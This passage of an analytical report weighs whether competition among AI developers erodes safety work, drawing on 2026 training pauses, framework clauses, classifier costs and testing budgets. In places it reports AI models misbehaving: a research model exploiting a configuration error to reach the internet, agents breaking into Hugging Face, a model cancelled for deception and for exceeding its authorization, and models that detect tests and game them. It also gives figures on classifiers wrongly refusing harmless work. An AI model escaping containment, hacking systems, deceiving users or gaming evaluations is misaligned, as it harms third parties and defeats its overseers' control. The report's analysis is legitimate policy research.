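OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a figure for the cost. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after the shutdown. Without knowing the original release date, an outsider can't tell whether customers received Astra late or whether OpenAI had enough spare time in its schedule to absorb the delay.

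The second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI used its own AI agents to look for ways out of the restricted systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI had cut off internet access by then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

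#### GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

OpenAI gave up more when it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was nearly finished and planned for release in October. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

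OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November to replace the model it had decided to scrap nearly two months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Google had meanwhile begun to release its Gemini 4 models. The GPT-6.2 launch came only days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing may be another coincidence, but it suggests that the launch was also aimed at investors. OpenAI was raising money too, and investors comparing the two companies would see its new model first.

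The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed OpenAI's weak November revenue on the cool reception of GPT-6.2, rather than on the wait for it. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a model that would have impressed customers in October may look ordinary once they have tried Gemini 4. GPT-6.1 might also have sold badly if OpenAI had released it, or done enough damage to cost the company more than the lost weeks did.

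Meta's delay of Muse is the hardest to assess because its length is unconfirmed. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so releasing an AI model late would have little visible effect on its accounts. Its advertising income also makes it easier for Meta to wait than for a company that depends on selling access to its models.

By December 2026, OpenAI's training pauses and both of Anthropic's interruptions to public access had ended, but the delay to Anthropic's next model was due to last until January. Mowshowitz had taken the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. The delay, announced a month later, went somewhat further than that.

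### Did the companies lose money by waiting?

Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $30 billion in early April and passed $47 billion in May, before the public had access to a Mythos-class model. Holding the model back could still have cost Anthropic money, because revenue might have grown even faster with an April release. If that release would have brought annualized revenue to $52 billion in May, for example, the restriction was costing Anthropic about $420 million a month.

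Nobody knows that missing figure, and it could be large or small. Anthropic kept selling its other models throughout, and some of them were new enough to bring in customers. The publicity about a model too dangerous to release may also have attracted buyers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may not obtain enough computing power to serve its customers, so it might not have been able to meet all the demand for a large and expensive model anyway. But customers who would have paid double for better results had to wait or spend their money elsewhere.

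Much of the growth also came before the restriction. The $30 billion run rate implied a rise of 58% in March alone, before Anthropic announced Mythos. A run rate taken from a month of such fast growth is very different from revenue over a longer period. Anthropic's filed accounts imply first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion, or only $18.9 billion a year. In the second quarter it booked $11.56 billion, or about $46 billion a year, so the figure it gave in May was close to what it eventually reported.

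OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and reports of its run rate have been too unreliable to show the effect of a two-week pause. Even perfect accounts for August would not show the effect of a training pause that month, because customers were paying for models that OpenAI had trained months before. Any loss would appear only when the next model came out late or weaker than planned.

Anthropic's third quarter is a better place to look for damage, but the cause is unclear. Revenue growth slowed sharply to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, according to the amended prospectus (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Mowshowitz suggests that customers disliked several recent Opus models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, that Fable had problems over data retention, and that demand may dip in summer. The suspension of Fable 5 could also have contributed, though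 it probably covered at most about two weeks of the quarter. Growth may also have slowed partly because Anthropic was already very large.

Rivals' actions also matter. OpenAI paused training in August and September, and Meta had delayed Muse by the middle of September. When several developers slow down in the same few months, each loses less ground than it would by stopping alone. Their experience is therefore better evidence about a partly shared slowdown than about what would happen if one company stopped while everyone else went at full speed. Google seems to have come closest to full speed, with its releases in October and November, and OpenAI had a disappointing autumn.

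The companies also chose to wait under unusual conditions. Anthropic restricted Mythos when it believed it was ahead. OpenAI stopped training after its agents had broken into another company, when continuing as normal might have led to another attack, lawsuits or a government order. In that situation, pausing can hurt a company less than continuing, but it can still do serious harm to a developer that has had no accident and only wants more time for tests.

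The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two interruptions to training lasted 14 and 11 days by its own count, while the leading model has typically stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for somewhat longer than seven weeks, but its lead protected it. So competition evidently allows delays of a few weeks, and perhaps two months for a company that is ahead. These cases don't show whether a developer would survive a delay of half a year.

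## Does competition reduce safety work?

A developer that can't delay a release for long can meet its date by doing less safety work first. It can shorten the tests, move safety staff to product work, or loosen its rules on when a model is too dangerous to sell. Customers would not notice any of this until something went wrong.

Outsiders can try to track how long a company gives testers with a model, how many people work on safety, how much computing power they get, what the company publishes about its tests, and what it promises in writing. These mostly measure effort, and more effort doesn't always make a model safer. A week of automated tests may find more than a month of manual ones, and a company can add to its safety staff by renaming a team. Effort can also rise in total while falling as a share. A developer that goes from 100 safety staff out of 1,000 employees to 200 out of 4,000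 has twice as many people working on safety, but they make up 5% of its employees instead of 10%.

### Shortened tests at OpenAI

Two press reports from before 2026 are still the best-known evidence that competition reduces testing. In one of them, from July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week that May. Some staff said they felt pressure to hurry because leaders had already set the launch date. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch was stressful. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week was enough to finish the tests but was not the best way to do them. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition with Google may have influenced the date.

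In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for safety testing that had once taken months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, a later reasoning model, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

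Four days later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave a fuller version of this reply. It said the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up with "this faster cadence". A small update to a well-tested model needs less work than a new model. But automated tests check for problems their designers thought of, and the GPT-4 tester was describing capabilities that took people a long time to find.

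OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires automated tests for every model it covers. Experts carry out longer investigations, called "deep dives", when the company's Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. The rules on testing set no minimum number of days, so a manager in a hurry could follow them and still give testers very little time.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that much and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had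 a lot more to do, and OpenAI broke up the team.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, and apparently didn't deliver it. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it didn't cover computing power acquired later. If the company's supply then grew tenfold, the team's share would have been 2% of the new total.

Competition probably made the promise harder to keep, since a chip used for safety research can't serve customers or train the next model. But a monopoly with too few chips would face the same choice. Fortune's sources said the team's requests failed, but their accounts don't show what managers would have done without close competition from Google and Anthropic.

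Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was increasing the computing power it uses to understand how its models reason and act, but gives no amount. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the jobs being monitored. That figure matches the company's 2023 promise only by coincidence, because the promise was about research across the company, while the monitoring checks particular jobs for signs of trouble.

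### Testing and staffing in 2026

OpenAI seems to have done more safety work in the second half of 2026, even though it faced stronger competitors than in 2024. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with training jobs until the jobs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). In November the company said it now wanted documents called safety cases to give stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and admitted that this slowed its releases. It had also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

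The most likely cause is the Hugging Face break-in, which makes the case hard to use as evidence about competition. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Rushing may have contributed to that mistake, but a company with no rivals could have made it too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, says that the company's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether its rivals applied comparable standards.

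Anthropic has moved staff towards safety without citing an accident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it reassigned more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Anthropic had about 5,600 employees, judging by the count of signatures on the July letter, so 100 people would be a little under 2% of them. They are probably a larger share of the researchers who make models more capable. We can't tell how much the safety staff grew without knowing how many people already worked on safety.

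Anthropic also held Claude Mythos back for longer than the two months between its announcement and general release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites an October message in which Amodei said the company had held the model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is much longer than GPT-4o's week, though Anthropic spent part of that time building safeguards and giving defenders early access.

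Tech Trenches is more sceptical about the latest delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or can check when the work starts. The blog accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to develop its successors raises a similar problem, because alignment, security and safety research are exempt and the company decides which projects belong in those categories.

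Even honest counts of testing days would be hard to compare over time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models now more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers can miss a dangerous capability. A developer that spends as many days on tests as it did in 2024 may therefore learn less from them.

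### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies have also written competition into their own safety rules. OpenAI's framework covers the possibility that a competitor releases a system with dangerous capabilities "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI could then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, provided that it first confirmed what had happened and met three conditions:

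- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It says publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can do less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, which is true up to a point. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop half of all attempts to misuse its model and OpenAI's stop 99%. If the results are independent, someone who tries both models succeeds with at least one 50.5% of the time. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards until they stopped only 60%, they would still be stronger than the rival's, but that person would succeed 70% of the time. The third condition would therefore not be enough without the first, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the first.

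Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. A reasonable defence is that the clause could discourage rivals from cutting corners, because a rival hoping to gain from OpenAI's caution would know that OpenAI might respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep each other to a slower pace for a similar reason. But the clause can deter only a rival that cares about OpenAI's response, and a company that publishes its model's weights and moves on may not care.

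A less noticed passage may matter more than the famous clause. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning how dangerous rivals' models already are and how well their makers protect them. The passage does not require a public announcement. A rival's carelessness could therefore lower OpenAI's standard even if OpenAI never invokes the famous clause.

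OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a simpler test. The company could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the newer version. The newer wording isn't necessarily weaker, but outsiders would find it harder to show that OpenAI had broken the rule.

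OpenAI does not seem to have announced any use of the clause about rivals. In September 2026 it classified Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability and said this required stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). It also began rewriting the framework that summer, and it is not yet clear whether the new version will keep the clause.

#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

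In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing models that crossed certain danger thresholds. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise for cases where Anthropic would stop while others continued. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* describes the exception in two ways, saying that Anthropic won't stop if a competitor has already released a similar system and that it won't stop if it believes it has no lead. The second description is much broader, because a company level with its rivals could continue even if none of them had released anything dangerous.

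Anthropic said it changed its written commitment because AI had advanced quickly, government action had been slow, and politicians had shifted towards "prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth". It also admitted that keeping strictly to the old approach could make it fall behind, City AM reports. This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened the commitment, because it comes from the company itself and is unflattering to a firm known for caution. However, Anthropic may have found it more comfortable to blame rivals and governments than to say it no longer wanted to keep the promise.

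Competition didn't weaken every commitment at the same time. That same week, the US defence secretary was threatening to end Anthropic's Pentagon contracts unless it accepted new terms for military use of Claude. Until then, Anthropic had refused to allow some uses in autonomous weapons and surveillance, at the risk of losing a large customer to less restrictive rivals.

Anthropic also later acted more cautiously than its new policy required, delaying pretraining in November even though Amodei thought the leading companies were close together. But a decision to wait is easier to reverse than a promise, and the February policy would give Anthropic a justification for ending the delay if a rival pulled ahead in January.

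### What biology and drug approval suggest

To test whether competition itself lowers quality, researchers need similar projects that faced different amounts of rivalry, and an objective measure of the results. AI developers don't provide either. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found both in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins.

Hill and Stein's study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that records when teams began and finished their work and how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. Proteins that looked more important attracted more competing teams, who finished faster and produced worse structures.

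Important proteins might just be harder to study. Hill and Stein checked this by looking at publicly funded groups whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. In those groups, promising projects were much less rushed and lost much less quality. If difficulty were the whole explanation, both kinds of team should have shown these effects about equally, so the evidence that competition caused them is fairly convincing.

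Another of their papers, *Scooped!*, measured the penalty for losing such races. Teams that came second received 20% fewer citations, or about 45% of the two papers' total. In a survey, structural biologists expected a larger penalty than this. They were apparently hurrying partly because they overestimated what they would lose, much as Altman seems to have overestimated how many users he would lose to Gemini 3.

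The same mechanism should apply to AI, since a developer deciding when to stop testing also weighs a better product against the chance of coming second, but the size of the effect may differ. AI developers should be less hurried than biologists because they can regain customers with their next model, while a protein team can't take back first place by publishing a better version a few weeks later. But the quality of a company's safety tests is harder to see than the quality of the protein structures in the biology study, which other scientists can check, so a developer can do worse testing with less harm to its reputation.

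Drug approvals show how time pressure can affect a safety check, though they don't isolate the effect of competition. A 1992 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration deadlines for reviewing new drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
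|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black box" warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare. FDA officials also disputed the data, although a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline with more safety problems. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches, and some would have caused safety problems however long the review took.

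The FDA has no competitors and doesn't profit when it approves a drug. An AI company testing its own product before a launch has a much stronger reason to finish on time. The drug study is therefore most relevant to cases like GPT-4o, where managers fixed a date before they had the results. It suggests that a fixed date can be dangerous even when reviewers have no money at stake, but its ratios can't be used to estimate how much more often a rushed AI model would fail.

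### Can companies compete to be safer?

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In his September essay, he wrote that Anthropic had tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he called a race to the top. In his later essay, he added that recruits and customers push other developers to copy good practices, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and doubts. For example, a bank is more likely to buy a model that doesn't leak its data, and an engineer who worries about AI may prefer an employer who shares the worry. Regulators can have the same effect by making life easier for companies with good records.

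Developers copy one another's safety commitments. Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, and OpenAI published its first framework that December. By 2025, 12 companies had published or updated such documents, according to Bengio and colleagues. Governments were also asking for these documents, so rivalry doesn't fully explain why companies published them. The best example of copying is OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators. But if one company's strict rule puts pressure on others to adopt it, dropping the rule removes some of that pressure. Anthropic dropped its best-known strict rule after less than three years.

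Customers seem to reward only some kinds of safety. They care whether a model is reliable and protects their data, because they suffer when it fails to. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from making a weapon, since that harm would fall mostly on other people. Some of these safeguards even make the product worse for the buyer, as Fable 5's cautious filters did. Competition could therefore improve reliability and data protection while weakening safeguards against misuse, and a company could truthfully publicize the improvement.

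The published grades fit this pattern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces results from the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Anthropic received a D for planning against existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, and Google DeepMind received a D-minus. Every other company failed, and Zhipu AI and DeepSeek scored zero. If buyers rewarded this kind of planning, at least one developer should have earned a good grade. However, the grades depend on judgement, the institute wants stricter limits on AI, and this edition came out before the pauses and new controls of 2026.

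The break-ins of 2026 were a rough test of whether customers punish unsafe developers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's revenue still grew, and press reports blamed OpenAI's weak autumn on its new model rather than on the attack. Some customers may have left over safety without saying so. But both leading suppliers had similar accidents within weeks of each other, so neither was an obviously safer choice for worried customers.

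The leading developers now treat some safety work as a joint effort. In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, but gave no details, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). A company that saw this work as an important selling point would have some reason to keep it to itself. OpenAI also reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. This support suggests that the market alone doesn't reward these tests enough to cover their cost, though the rule could also help OpenAI by burdening its smaller competitors.

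Most experts probably believe that competition makes AI more dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical countermeasures, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

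These numbers summarise opinions. The questionnaire described the risk as competition "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so experts were rating how bad the effect would be rather than whether it exists. The paper's many authors include Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticises the race narrative, and The Anh Han, who co-wrote the racing experiment, so the survey isn't fully independent of that work.

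Legal requirements may produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that most risk management is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are starting to require some of it by law. OpenAI says it now has a separate governance document explaining how it meets California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If regulators also made every developer report its testing days, safety staff and computing power in the same way, researchers could see whether those numbers fall when a rival takes the lead.

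## What do precautions before release cost?

Most precautions with published prices are cheap for a frontier developer. Precautions can use money and computing power, take time, or make the model less useful, for example by causing it to refuse harmless requests. Delaying a release can cost far more than the tests that cause the delay, but the amount depends on how customers react, which nobody has measured well.

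### Filtering requests and answers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one of its safeguards, Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers, and block exchanges that seem to help with making weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated that they added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run Claude and raised the share of requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

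Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% rather than taking it from Anthropic's bills. They applied estimated costs per token to a random sample of real requests and assumed that engineers would run the classifiers efficiently. They measured refusals on 5,000 real conversations, so the increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 more refusals. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's web summary of the study, the increase was not statistically significant.

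The 0.38-point figure also applies only to a version that blocked help with chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic, which no company could have sold, so early measurements can be a poor guide to how much a safeguard will refuse after more engineering.

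*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that needs much less computation. A simple check reuses calculations Claude made while writing its answer, and passes only about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The table compares the older design with three newer ones.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Share of real requests refused |
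|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One large classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Simple check, then a large classifier (final design) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the final design adds roughly 1% to computing costs. That is plausible, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. But the figure is for Claude Opus 4, one of the company's more expensive models, and the same large classifier would probably add a higher percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

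Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, but that figure compares the new 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points of 2025. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the fall was only about 32%. Two of the other designs refused fewer requests than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, but the study counted all refusals, including any that were justified.

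Cunningham and colleagues ran the final design on a month of real traffic as a "shadow deployment", in which it recorded what it would have blocked but didn't block anything. This is a sensible way to test a filter, but it can't show whether refusals drive customers away.

The improvement is large in dollar terms. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. If a quarter of that was spent on answering customers, a safeguard that added 23.7% to that expense would cost about $530 million over the half-year, and one that added 1% about $22 million.

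### Who gets refused

A low average rate of wrong refusals can hide a serious loss for a small group of customers. If 1% of requests come from biologists, and a filter wrongly refuses 5% of theirs and nobody else's, the average is 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in wrong refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a study by researchers outside Anthropic, found much higher rates of wrong refusal in one specialist task, screening biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused almost none. A biotechnology company would find Sonnet 5 close to useless for this job, even if most of Anthropic's customers never encountered a wrong refusal.

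Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins in the test, compared with 82.8% for Sonnet 5, and made about a sixth as many wrong refusals. So a developer can sometimes avoid much of the lost usefulness while staying almost as cautious. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much usefulness any one safeguard removes.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of a model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They searched every document for words on a list. Documents with at least two of the words, roughly 8% of the main training text, went to a small AI model that judged whether the content was a problem. In their strictest version, they skipped this second check and removed all of these documents.

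O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the second check took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost less than $9,000.

The 0.83% figure understates the machine time that filtering took. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter for each token, training one of these models took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations. If each chip managed 400 trillion a second, the same 80 chips would need about eight days, so the filtering run took nearly a fifth as long as training. Much of the difference probably comes from the word search, which ran on ordinary processors and isn't included in a count of the AI model's calculations.

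The share should be smaller for a frontier model. The compute needed for filtering grows with the amount of text, while the compute needed for training also grows with the size of the model. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the share would fall from 0.83% to about 0.08%. But O'Brien and colleagues tested only models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and a frontier developer might want a more careful filter that uses more compute.

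A developer could instead train the model on everything and suppress the dangerous knowledge afterwards. This is probably cheap too, because it takes only a short extra round of training. But in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtering held up more than ten times better than these later methods. They recommend combining filtering with other safeguards, which the developer would also have to pay for.

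A developer that discovers after training that its filter removed something valuable may have to train the model again. In this respect filtering is riskier than later steps, which are fairly easy to redo. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that individual training programmes for the 2026 generation of frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Outside tests and audits

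The price of outside testing depends on what the testers do. Anthropic paid outsiders a total of $95,000 to test the prototype described by Sharma and colleagues. The testers worked an estimated 4,720 hours, so they earned about $20 an hour on average. The rate was low because Anthropic mostly paid for results, and many testers earned little or nothing. The total doesn't include the time of the staff who ran the programme and judged the results.

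Automated tests can also be expensive. Tech Jack Solutions' *EvalEval Coalition* reports that one run of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which measures how well models carry out tasks, costs about $40,000. The run included 21,730 attempts by nine models, at a little under $2 an attempt. The price varied by a factor of 33 depending on the software that connected the model to its tools. The leaderboard measures ability rather than safety, but a developer that tests whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack pays for the same kind of computing.

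Testing the newest models is becoming more expensive because models often do better when they can think for longer. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, contrasts this with the price of a fixed level of ability, which falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. A developer therefore pays the most for testing just before release, when a model's abilities are new, and could run the same tests for much less a year later.

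A full audit, in which outsiders also examine the company's practices, has no standard price. *NTIA's Required Evaluations*, part of a report by a US government agency, cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another group told the agency that audit costs were modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both could be right, because a $500,000 audit would be a heavy expense for a start-up but only 0.17% of the cost of a $300 million training programme.

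### Complying with the law

There seems to be no official estimate of what a frontier developer pays to comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or with California's and New York's frontier AI laws. People have instead used older figures, which differ because they describe different products.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. That estimate predates the code by several years. At 17%, compliance for a $300 million frontier model would cost $51 million, far more than any estimate made for models of that kind.

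The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reached a much lower figure for large general-purpose models. It assumed that a developer would need an outside evaluation, technical documents, a quality management system and, to test each model, five extra staff for at least three months. The estimated cost was about €820,000, or 1.34% of the investment, for a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations, and about €1.4 million, or 0.07%, for one trained with 10²⁶.

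The Future Society, a think tank, was arguing for stricter rules than negotiators were considering at the time, so it had reason to prefer a low estimate. It also counted the full price of the chips as investment in one model, although a developer can reuse them. If four models shared the chips and other hardware, the 0.07% would rise to about 0.26%, which is still small. A more serious problem is that it based its estimate on a European Parliament draft, before the final law and the code existed.

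The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment provides the closest thing to an official figure, and The Future Society used it for part of its estimate. The Commission expected technical documents for a "high-risk" AI system to cost €20,000–30,000 and a quality management system about €330,000. "High-risk" here refers to AI used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, not to frontier models.

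The code's chapter on safety and security should apply to only 5 to 15 companies at a time, according to interface, a European think tank. These companies are among those best able to pay. Even if the true cost were ten times The Future Society's estimate for the largest model it considered, it would be €14 million per model. But a fixed cost of that size would matter more to a new company trying to reach the frontier than to OpenAI or Google.

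### Computing power for safety research

Safety research is expensive mainly because it uses computing power that a developer could use for something else. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" and warns that demand has historically exceeded supply (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

In Gan's model, a developer starts with 50% of its computing power in research on making AI more capable, 45% in serving customers and an assumed 5% in safety research. If the developer doubled the safety share by taking computing power from serving customers, it would have a ninth less for them, but its new AI systems would not be delayed.

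Taking the same amount from capability research would slow it by only about 5%, because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. An 18-month development period would then take about 18 days longer. Customers would keep their present service but wait slightly longer for better models.

Gan finds that the second option is cheaper for a developer that already puts more than about 64% of its computing power into capability research. One frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that may have gone to free users or internal work, so the figure doesn't prove that the developer is above the threshold.

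### What a four-week delay might cost

As an illustration, suppose a developer with $60 billion a year in revenue holds back a model for four weeks of extra tests and loses 5% of its sales during the wait. It would normally take in about $4.6 billion in that time, so it loses about $230 million. If the customers behind those lost sales stay away for a year, it loses $3 billion.

The tests might cost $5 million, which equals about 15 hours of lost sales at this rate. Managers who want to limit the cost of a precaution should therefore focus more on how long customers stay away than on the testing bill.

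How long customers stay away can also matter more than how long the delay lasts. If a two-week delay reduces sales by 1% for a year, it costs $0.6 billion, more than twice the loss from the four-week delay after which everyone returned. The usage records from OpenRouter suggest that many customers stay with a developer through a short gap, but a large company that signs with a competitor during the wait may not be free to return for a year or more.

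Lost sales aren't the same as lost profit. The developer still has to pay for the computers it has rented, but it can use some of them for research while fewer customers need them. Some customers will only postpone their spending until the new model arrives. But the loss could also be larger, because the example leaves out new customers whom an earlier release would have attracted.

Some safety tests don't delay a release because they run alongside other work. If a developer needs six weeks to prepare a product for launch, it can run six weeks of safety tests in the same period. The tests cause a delay only if they start late, take longer than the other work or find something the developer has to fix.

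### Precautions without a price

Several of the most demanding precautions of 2026 have no published price. Anthropic has not said what its 14-day wait, moving staff to safety work or admitting outside evaluators cost. OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly adds 20% overhead, but outsiders cannot convert that into dollars without knowing the size of the jobs it covers. Neither company has published the price of the security that prevents thieves from copying a model.

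Most existing figures come from developers, who may want them to look high or low depending on the audience. A company selling a model wants customers to think its safeguards hardly slow the model down or get in their way. The same company may emphasise the expense when it opposes a law or explains why a product is late. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus, written for investors, plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

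Publishing more figures would help, but some of the necessary records are confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same problem with safety claims and proposes that outside experts check them with secure access to the company's systems. The experts could check claims about cost in the same way, by comparing computing bills with and without a safeguard, counting wrong refusals separately for groups such as chemists and biologists, and looking up the release date a company had planned before it announced a delay.

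## Is prevention cheaper than repair after release?

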